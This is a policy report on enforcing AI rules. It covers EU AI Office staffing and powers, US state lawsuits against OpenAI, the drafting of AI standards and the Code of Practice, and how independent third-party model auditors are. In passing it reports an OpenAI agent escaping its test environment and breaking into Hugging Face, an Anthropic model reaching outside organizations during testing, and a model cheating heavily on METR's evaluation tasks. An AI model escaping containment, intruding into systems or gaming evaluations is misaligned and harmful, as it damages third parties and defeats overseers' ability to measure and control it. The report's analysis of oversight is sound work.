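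Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. The Next Web notes that a company can be fined for refusing a request or blocking a test even if nothing is wrong with its model. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would allow a fine of about $1 billion in 2027.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the European Commission can ask for a model's weights and for the same access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

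The same regulation gives the Commission some protection against long submissions. A company must answer the Commission's preliminary findings succinctly and within set length limits, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. But the company gets at least 21 days to reply, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole case file. The Commission's staff must decide which documents contain business secrets and who may read them.

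### A small staff with growing duties

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models.

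The two units of the EU AI Office that matter most for enforcement, the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, have 71 staff between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Much of the rest of the office promotes AI research and its use in Europe.

McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis describes about 40 contract positions opening during 2027. These appear to be the same posts. If so, many of the new staff will arrive too late for the first cases.

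Filling all of them would bring the two units to about 111 people. Christoph cites a report in which Pour Demain, a think tank, found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had asked for over 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025, the size that Virkkunen had promised for the team enforcing the EU's law on online platforms, according to European Business Review.

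The office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, so the two units have roughly two people for each. That is a higher ratio than at many regulators, but a few of these companies train models that need weeks of expert testing, and the units also have other work. Recent amendments to the AI Act made the office responsible for AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 people for such added duties. The time new staff spend on these duties will not reduce the existing shortage.

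The Commission can also call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, most of them academics. It can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without a separate selection process. The panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, about models escaping control, according to the Commission. The panel gives the office access to expertise it might never manage to hire, but its members have other jobs and cannot run an investigation day to day.

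National authorities, which enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems (not models), seem to be worse off. Member states had to name a single point of contact by August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contacts for only eight of the 27. "Most member states are almost broke," said Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (2025). Poland decided to put its AI specialists in one new regulator so that its agencies would not compete to hire them, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. The EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, which gives these authorities more time.

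### Why the office hires slowly

Pay is one obstacle to hiring at the EU AI Office. Job postings in 2025 offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, with very low taxes, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That is good pay for an academic but far less than leading developers offer. The EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to offer more, whereas the British institute can add its technical allowance.

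The office also turns away people who would accept the salary. Staff must be EU citizens, which excludes most experts in Britain and the United States, and the office faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Many of Europe's own AI experts have moved to America or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The scientific panel partly avoids this problem because its members include Americans, Canadians and Britons.

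The hiring procedure also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, until the summer of 2026. Higher pay would not have shortened that wait. At least two of the office's staff left for the British institute in 2025, so the office can lose people to another government as well as to developers.

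The Commission could fix some of these hiring problems without spending much money, for instance by making job offers faster. Changing the citizenship rule would be harder, because it applies to EU staff generally.

### The first requests for information

Before using its new powers, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which companies explain how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the office's first choice even after August 2, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough. Dialogue takes less work than litigation, but a company can draw it out, as the EU's long wait for access to Mythos suggests.

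Accounts differ on when the first formal requests went out. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of these models, dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported on them two days later in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so they went out before September. The later date in some reports comes from a Commission statement on September 1, which The Star covered in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

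The questions varied by company. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Selected developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside testers, and whether they act on the testers' advice. Virkkunen said the office had skipped some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

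The office can easily send the same questionnaire to 30 companies, but judging the answers takes a lot of work, especially if a company describes its security in general terms and the office has to decide what is missing.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The requests that drew the most attention concern two incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Its source is Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

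The companies may have a strong legal defense. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system, and nobody planned these agents' attacks.

The Commission could respond by citing Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. It could argue that a developer whose agents can break out of a test has failed to do this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter made a similar argument to Bloomberg. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for any model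 that was already on sale when the test took place. The companies could separately object that the incidents happened before the Commission's power to impose fines began.

If the courts side with the companies, regulators will lack the authority they need, and hiring more staff would not change that. For now, their staff have to prepare for the argument over authority as well as the technical one.

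Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not establish that either company broke the law. The Commission would have to set out preliminary findings and consider the company's response before it could impose a fine. The company could challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

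The Commission could also settle. If a company offers to change its practices to deal with a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission make the promise binding and take no further action, which would save years of litigation. But the developer knows far better than the Commission which promises would constrain it, so the office needs good technical staff to negotiate as well as to investigate.

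### State lawsuits against OpenAI

American state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have gone straight to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California sued on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

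OpenAI took in about $109 million a day in the third quarter, so even a $100 million defense would cost it less than one day's revenue. A state attorney general has to pay for lawyers and experts from a budget that the legislature sets and that also covers many other kinds of cases. California's Department of Justice has thousands of employees, but a small state may have only a few consumer protection lawyers.

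States can narrow this gap by working together. In a multistate coalition, a few states usually lead the investigation while the others contribute staff or money and share the evidence. If a case needs $16 million of work, eight states could pay $2 million each. They save less if each state has to sue in its own courts, because each must then argue its own law before a different judge. Separate suits also cost the defendant more, but the expense matters less to a company with OpenAI's revenue.

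In the best-known coalition, 46 states settled with the tobacco industry in 1998 for about $206 billion over 25 years, a sum no state could have obtained alone. But coalitions can be slow, and members may disagree about whether to accept a settlement.

Many states can also hire private law firms that advance the costs of a case and receive a share of the money if the state wins. Texas used outside firms when it sued Meta over facial recognition in 2022. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion.

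This arrangement only works for certain cases. Suppose a firm would have to spend $20 million, sees an even chance of winning, and would receive 20 percent of the proceeds. It would need to expect a payout of $200 million just to break even:

0.5 × 0.2 × $200 million = $20 million

A firm would have no financial reason to take a case in which the state mainly wanted a developer to test its models more carefully, since there would be little money to share. It might also prefer an early cash settlement to one that put strict conditions on the developer. The state can guard against this by keeping control of settlement decisions, but it then needs some experienced lawyers of its own.

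### Who enforces California's and New York's AI laws

California's SB 53 relies on existing state offices rather than a new regulator. Developers send their incident reports and confidential risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, about as much as OpenAI takes in every 13 minutes.

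The small penalties also make outside law firms less useful. A 20 percent share of a $1 million penalty would be $200,000, which would hardly pay for one expert witness in a complicated case. The state's own lawyers would have to do the work, and they could probably recover far more in the same time on a consumer protection case with thousands of violations. But SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and lets them sue over retaliation, so the attorney general may learn of violations without searching for them.

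New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets up an office within the Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for the office's costs. The attorney general can sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department has long supervised rich companies such as banks and insurers, but it will have to find people who understand advanced AI models.

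New York's design looks better suited to routine supervision because the office will have its own income and a list of the companies it oversees. California's attorney general has to find time for SB 53 among many other laws. But neither state's penalties are high enough to worry a leading developer much. Such a company may have more to fear from the publicity, or from a larger lawsuit that uses evidence from a case under one of these laws.

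### What happened under EU privacy and platform law

The EU has spent years enforcing other laws against large technology companies. Its record shows how long such cases can take:

| Case | Opened | Decided | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, shopping search (competition law) | November 2010 | June 2017 | €2.4 billion |
| LinkedIn, targeted advertising (privacy law) | August 2018 | October 2024 | €310 million |
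| Meta, data transfers to the US (privacy law) | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok, data transfers to China (privacy law) | September 2021 | May 2025 | €530 million |
| X, deceptive design and transparency (Digital Services Act) | December 2023 | December 2025 | €120 million |
| Apple, app store terms (Digital Markets Act) | March 2024 | April 2025 | €500 million |

Ireland's data protection regulator handled all three privacy cases because the companies have their European headquarters there. By the start of 2026 it had imposed more than €4 billion in fines but collected only about €20 million. The companies can appeal, and the regulator cannot collect a fine until the courts have confirmed it. Most of the money may eventually arrive, but until then the regulator must keep paying lawyers to defend decisions it made years ago.

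Ireland's privacy regulator is small for the companies it oversees, which may partly explain its slow record. In the Meta case, however, it did not want to impose a fine, and the other EU privacy regulators overruled it. A larger staff might have finished the case sooner but still opposed a fine.

The AI Act avoids that problem because the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, works similarly for the largest ones. Its main duties for them began in August 2023. By January 2024 the Commission had opened a case against X and sent formal questions to 17 companies on a single day, as The Star's *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024) reported. The Commission started cases quickly but took two years to finish the one against X. Christoph points out that the team behind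 these cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition enforcement.

The Apple decision took only 13 months. The Digital Markets Act lists specific things that the largest platforms must and must not do, and it sets the Commission a target of finishing such cases within a year. A regulator needs less time to show that a company broke a specific prohibition than to show that it assessed its risks badly. Enforcing the AI Act's duties on systemic risk would require the latter, so the X case is probably the better guide. If the Commission opened cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 and they took as long as the X case, decisions would come at the end of 2028. By then the models involved in the incidents will be long out of date, which makes interim measures and binding promises more useful than in a slower industry.

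Political pressure can also hold a regulator back. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to the law firm Sorainen. The Next Web reports that President Trump then threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. The Commission has to consider such threats before it fines an American AI company, and hiring more investigators would not make that decision easier.

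### Can a few cases deter many companies?

A regulator does not have to pursue every violation, because winning one well-chosen case may lead other companies to change their behavior to avoid being next. Christoph argues that this happened under the Digital Services Act, where platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. Christoph does not measure the change, but the argument is plausible. If it is right, early cases can have some effect long before any fine.

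Taking action against a few companies to deter the rest suits AI developers better than it suits the employers covered by New York City's hiring law. The Commission sent requests to a few dozen companies, and only some of those build the most powerful models. With so few developers, each can see that it might be the next to face action, and the largest employ lawyers who will read every decision closely.

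The size of the fine still matters. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly sales could skip a safety test that would delay a new model by a month and cost it a tenth of that month's sales, or about $420 million. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, so skipping the test would pay unless the developer saw at least a 28 percent chance of receiving that fine. If it expected a fine of only $500 million, the chance would have to be about 83 percent. A regulator that brings one case every few years is unlikely to convince developers that the risk is that high.

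A ban on selling a model in the EU could cost a company far more than a fine, and so could the damage to its reputation. The Commission might therefore deter companies more with a credible threat to restrict a model than with a series of fines. To make that threat credible, it needs enough technical staff to show quickly that a model is dangerous, and leaders willing to upset both European customers and the American government.

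OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the July incidents themselves. If the Commission makes these incidents its first case and punishes the companies severely, other developers might describe their own accidents as vaguely as the law allows. The Commission could reduce that risk by lowering fines for companies that disclose incidents promptly and reserving the harshest penalties for those that hide them.

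Losing would be worse for a small office than for a large one. If the ruling were that the research exemption covers escaped agents, the companies could use it to resist later requests about testing, and the office would have spent much of its staff's time on the case. The Commission could start with a safer case, such as one against a company that refused to answer its questions. That would be easier to prove and would protect the Commission's access to information, though it would do little about the break-ins that prompted the investigation.

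## Who writes the technical standards for AI?

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. For example, a company must reduce the risk to people's health, safety and rights to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't specify how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable. A private committee is working on these standards, and many of its members work for companies that sell AI.

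### How a standard gains legal force

The European Commission starts the process by sending a formal request to one or more of Europe's three recognized standards organizations. In May 2023 it asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for AI, and it revised the request in 2025, after the AI Act had passed. It left out the third, ETSI, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there, according to *Bias baked in* by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

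CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Experts in its five working groups draft the standards and try to reach consensus. Each country's standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, has its own AI committee, which agrees on a national position. When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment and vote on it. They normally vote again on the final version.

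The Commission then checks whether the standard does what the law requires. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard gets the presumption of compliance only after this publication, and the Commission's revised request limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers. A company can ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, but few will want the extra work and legal risk.

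The European Commission can observe the drafting but has no vote. In February 2026 it said that seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that handles regulation and compliance. The observers explain the law to the experts and point out problems, but do not write the text. None of the committee's AI standards had yet appeared in the Official Journal.

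### Who has time to draft

Anyone can try to join through a national standards body, but taking part requires money and time. Some bodies charge high membership fees, and experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said that attending the meetings and pulling together everyone's comments was a full-time job.

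Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21's experts for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Those from large companies tended to work in teams. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money for the work. A team can send someone to each working group and have a colleague write comments between meetings, while an expert working alone has to choose which drafts to read.

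Drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, risk management can submit it, and the other participants then spend their time amending the company's text.

Multinationals can also join the national committee of every country where they have a branch. One expert described a meeting where seven people from seven countries, all with the same line manager, made very similar points, which at first looked like consensus. Consultants make this harder to spot, because they don't have to disclose whose interests they are paid to represent.

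### Counting the seats

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. For its January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, or whom other members described as belonging. It found 143. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23, or 16 percent, came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 percent, from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

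Three national bodies do publish lists of their members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the corporate share at 56 percent in France, 50 percent in the United Kingdom and 58 percent in the Netherlands. (Britain still takes part in European standards work after leaving the EU.) Civil society had 4 percent of the French seats and two of the 89 British seats. These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count because they come from official lists.

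The LinkedIn count left out members who don't mention the committee online, and the researchers could not confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one. The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If the true number was 200 and all 143 people counted were members, the count missed 57. The share from companies and consultancies could then be from 39 percent, if none of the 57 came from industry, to 68 percent, if they all did.

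The Commission's statements seem to conflict. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry had the majority. In February 2026 it cited a survey, begun in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or who counted as independent. How consultants were classified could affect the result a lot. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list had all called themselves independent, its non-industry share would rise from 45 to 62 percent.

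The Commission also defends industry's large role by arguing that standards are highly technical and that companies are their main users. Both points are true, and a committee without engineers from AI companies would probably write tests that nobody could run. But these are weaker reasons for letting companies decide how much discrimination is acceptable, because that decision doesn't depend mainly on engineering knowledge.

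None of these counts measures how much each member contributes. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work in practice and that at most five write the text. If three of those five work for large companies, it makes little difference whether companies hold 40 or 60 percent of the seats.

### From seats to influence

The clearest attempt to get a ready-made text adopted was in quality management, the procedures a company follows to keep its products in line with the law. In 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI. A Microsoft employee, Marta Janczarski, edited it and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt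 ISO/IEC 42001.

The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. That standard deals with how an organization runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products. It also uses "risk" differently from the Act, to mean risk to the organization. The same expert said that this would have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profit. JTC 21 went through the standard line by line, keeping what fitted European law and replacing the rest. The working group agreed unanimously on its own draft in October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

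The argument over the companies' preferred text delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, and the text remained the starting point for the European draft. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Seven of those international standards named an editor, and six of the seven editors represented companies.

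Other signs of company influence are less convincing. Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations, but the head of a delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on. One JTC 21 expert pointed out that a skilled head can still sway others by asking a question at the right moment or supporting a proposal halfheartedly. Microsoft also hosted a committee meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November, but the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

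Consumer and labor groups have gained some positions too. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote the quality management draft. ETUC leads a group on making the committee more inclusive. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but they did not name a clause they had changed. No published record traces a specific clause in JTC 21's drafts to a consumer or labor group, or to a company's proposal. The committee's minutes are confidential, and its code of conduct restricts members from revealing other participants' identities or employers.

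Gornet found another problem that more balanced committee membership might not fix. Technical specialists found the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confusing, and standards bodies avoided hard choices about values by keeping their texts general. The main standard on trustworthiness therefore risked repeating what the law already required. A vague standard suits a company that wants to do little, but the vagueness could also result from honest disagreement among people trying to reach consensus on time.

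### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September and asked the Commission 13 questions in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

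Anjinho relied on two rulings by the EU's highest court. In 2016 it held that the Commission must monitor the work of standards organizations in detail. In 2024 it held that harmonized standards are part of EU law, so there is an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards organizations produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the rulings.

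The Commission replied that a draft is not yet law, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. It said it had to refuse access to them to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also disclosed that the experts' platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not whom the expert works for. Even the officials who monitor the drafting therefore have no official record of how many drafters work for a particular company.

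In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that important questions about transparency remained open and asked for a meeting (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). She closed the case on November 25. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She noted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would review the substance of each standard before approving it, and was working to involve civil society more. She encouraged it to push the standards bodies to be more open and suggested how.

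The decision clears the Commission of breaching its duties, but it does not establish that the committee is balanced. The documents also remain closed for now, because the Ombudsman can only make suggestions and recommendations.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

JTC 21 missed the Commission's August 2025 deadline for the standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply a year later. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the Act's broad terms required.

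In October 2025 the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work tried to speed up JTC 21's standards. It allowed the committee to publish a standard without the final vote if the national bodies had approved the draft at the public comment stage. It also asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would see those drafts only for final comments. Some experts objected, and the chair drew up a plan to address their concerns. The shortcuts saved time, but they probably favored members with large teams, who were the most likely to be active already.

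In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under its proposal, the rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. That would have given any company that disliked the rules a reason to slow the committee down. The Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys.

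Companies that sell high-risk systems gained 16 months in the first case and a year in the second. Those that had done little to prepare gained the most, while those that had prepared on time lost an advantage over their competitors. Small firms also benefited because they depend more on standards than companies that can pay lawyers to interpret the Act. Job applicants and borrowers must wait longer for protection.

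Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately causing delays because they preferred to keep the work at the international level, where civil society is weaker. The dispute over the international management standard fits this suspicion but does not prove it, since companies could have backed that standard simply because they already followed it. The work was also difficult, partly because Europe had never before used harmonized standards to protect fundamental rights. About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

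### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act does not rely on JTC 21 for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Until a harmonized standard exists, a developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, though following the code does not give it a formal presumption of compliance.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Because the independent experts wrote the text, a developer could not put forward its own policy as the first draft for others to amend.

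Developers had better access than anyone else, because they attended dedicated workshops with the chairs that other participants did not. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the drafting was at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21, and that developers would do most of the work. The second claim is doubtful because the chairs controlled the text. But when a developer told the chairs at a workshop that a safety measure was impractical, nobody from a consumer group or a university was there to question it.

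Unlike JTC 21's confidential drafts, the Code's drafts were published, so readers can see what changed. The first, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for them to consider. Under the final Code of July 2025, developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also check for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over which of those count.

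That change suited developers, and civil society groups criticized it. There was also a legal argument for it, because the AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate. It is unclear from the drafts whether that argument or the developers persuaded the chairs.

Developers didn't get everything they wanted. The final Code requires independent outsiders to test the most powerful models, with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign it, arguing that it went beyond the Act, while groups representing authors and publishers complained that its copyright chapter was too weak.

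### Paying for experts, or changing who drafts

The EU already funds some underrepresented groups to take part in standards work. On average, it gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. The total, about €4.2 million a year, covers standards of every kind, not only AI standards. Other EU grants help individual experts take part.

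A Commission evaluation found that this money offsets most of the four organizations' participation costs, but Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees called it insufficient. Both can be right, because a grant may pay for the two meetings a union attends but not the five others it would need to attend to keep up with a company's team. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, so the money seems to buy a presence, though ECOS mostly just monitors the AI work.

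More money would help these groups write proposals and answer technical arguments, but it would not give them a vote. Under EU law the four organizations can take part in European standards work, but only the national bodies vote on drafts. The four organizations also have no automatic right to join the international committees, where many of the texts begin. Funding consumer and labor experts to join the national committees might therefore do more than funding another observer in Brussels.

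Publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients would cost much less. The Commission objects that its own rules for expert groups would not work here because they require members to declare no conflict of interest, which would exclude every AI company. But CEN and CENELEC could require disclosure without excluding anyone or losing income from selling standards. Other members could then notice when seven national experts share an employer.

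Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, propose a larger change. Under their "twin track" approach, the standards organizations would keep writing standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over the drafting when a company's interests conflict with those of the people its product affects, or when the issue is politically contested. It would issue the results as "common specifications," which the AI Act already allows and which give the same presumption of compliance as harmonized standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, has also recommended common specifications, along with a public institute to develop benchmarks for questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly.

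The twin-track approach would give decisions about rights to a public body accountable to the Parliament, but it would not remove the capacity gap. The AI Office would need enough experts to write specifications as well as review them, and companies would still have more people to send to its consultations. The Code of Practice suggests a partial solution, since the Commission brought in independent experts to draft it instead of using its own staff.

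In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It also said it might issue guidance to make up for the delay. If it waits until JTC 21 has finished, it may have little time to write common specifications before the rules apply in December 2027.

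## How independent can third-party AI auditors be of the companies they test?

Standards and codes of practice do little unless someone checks that developers follow them. Regulators don't have enough staff to do this, so several new laws and bills give the job to third-party auditors. An auditor can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer for access, because nobody else can provide an unreleased model.

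### Who the auditors are and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It is funded mostly by donations, with a small contract from the EU AI Office, and says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. It now also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. In an older post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR would accept some such donations and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives."

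In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is almost five times the American testing center's budget for fiscal 2026, though the commitments may cover several years. METR does accept free use of developers' models, and in one investigation it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

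Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive the people who use and train them. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. It cited fast-growing demand for its tests and set up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. If developers buy that software, Apollo will be testing its own customers. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position at Enron, an energy company that paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Enron later collapsed in a fraud that Andersen had failed to expose.

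The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) mainly works on how auditing should be done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), an AVERI-led study, puts METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. It estimates that only a few hundred people, including government testers, work full-time on outside safety testing of the most advanced models. Several of the study's contributors work for METR or Apollo, which would gain from the extra auditing it calls for, but the study bluntly describes the weaknesses of these organizations' current testing.

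Commercial firms such as Irregular, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test models' hacking abilities or try to break their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say that outside testers in general are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Testers that take both can at least disclose it. For example, Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, names its paid work for developers, including xAI and Anthropic, and lists every donation of $70,000 or more.

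### The terms of an engagement

The developer normally chooses who tests its model, and it may not tell the public whom it chose. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. METR can choose which models to test on its own only when they are already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Three had no company involvement, all on Chinese models. The other 12 were partnerships, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

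Brundage and colleagues found that testers rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch and often have only days. Some of that time is wasted when the developer changes the model mid-test or caps the number of questions so tightly that the test can't finish. Longer engagements have begun to appear. In November 2026, Apollo described a four-month pilot with OpenAI that had six evaluators and covered training and internal use as well as the usual tests.

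Testers also need to see more than a model's answers. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What the tester gets | How common it was in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the tester's own prompts | Usual |
| Gray-box | A partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning | A few short pilots |
| White-box | The model's weights and everything it computes | Very rare |
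| Outside-the-box | Training details, internal documents, staff, or a version without safeguards | A few pilots, with one known staff interview |

For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) got the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. A tester who could see only the final answers might have missed some of the cheating and published the higher figure.

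For a review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work (METR, 2026). An outsider who has read the full version can tell the public whether the company had good reasons for its redactions.

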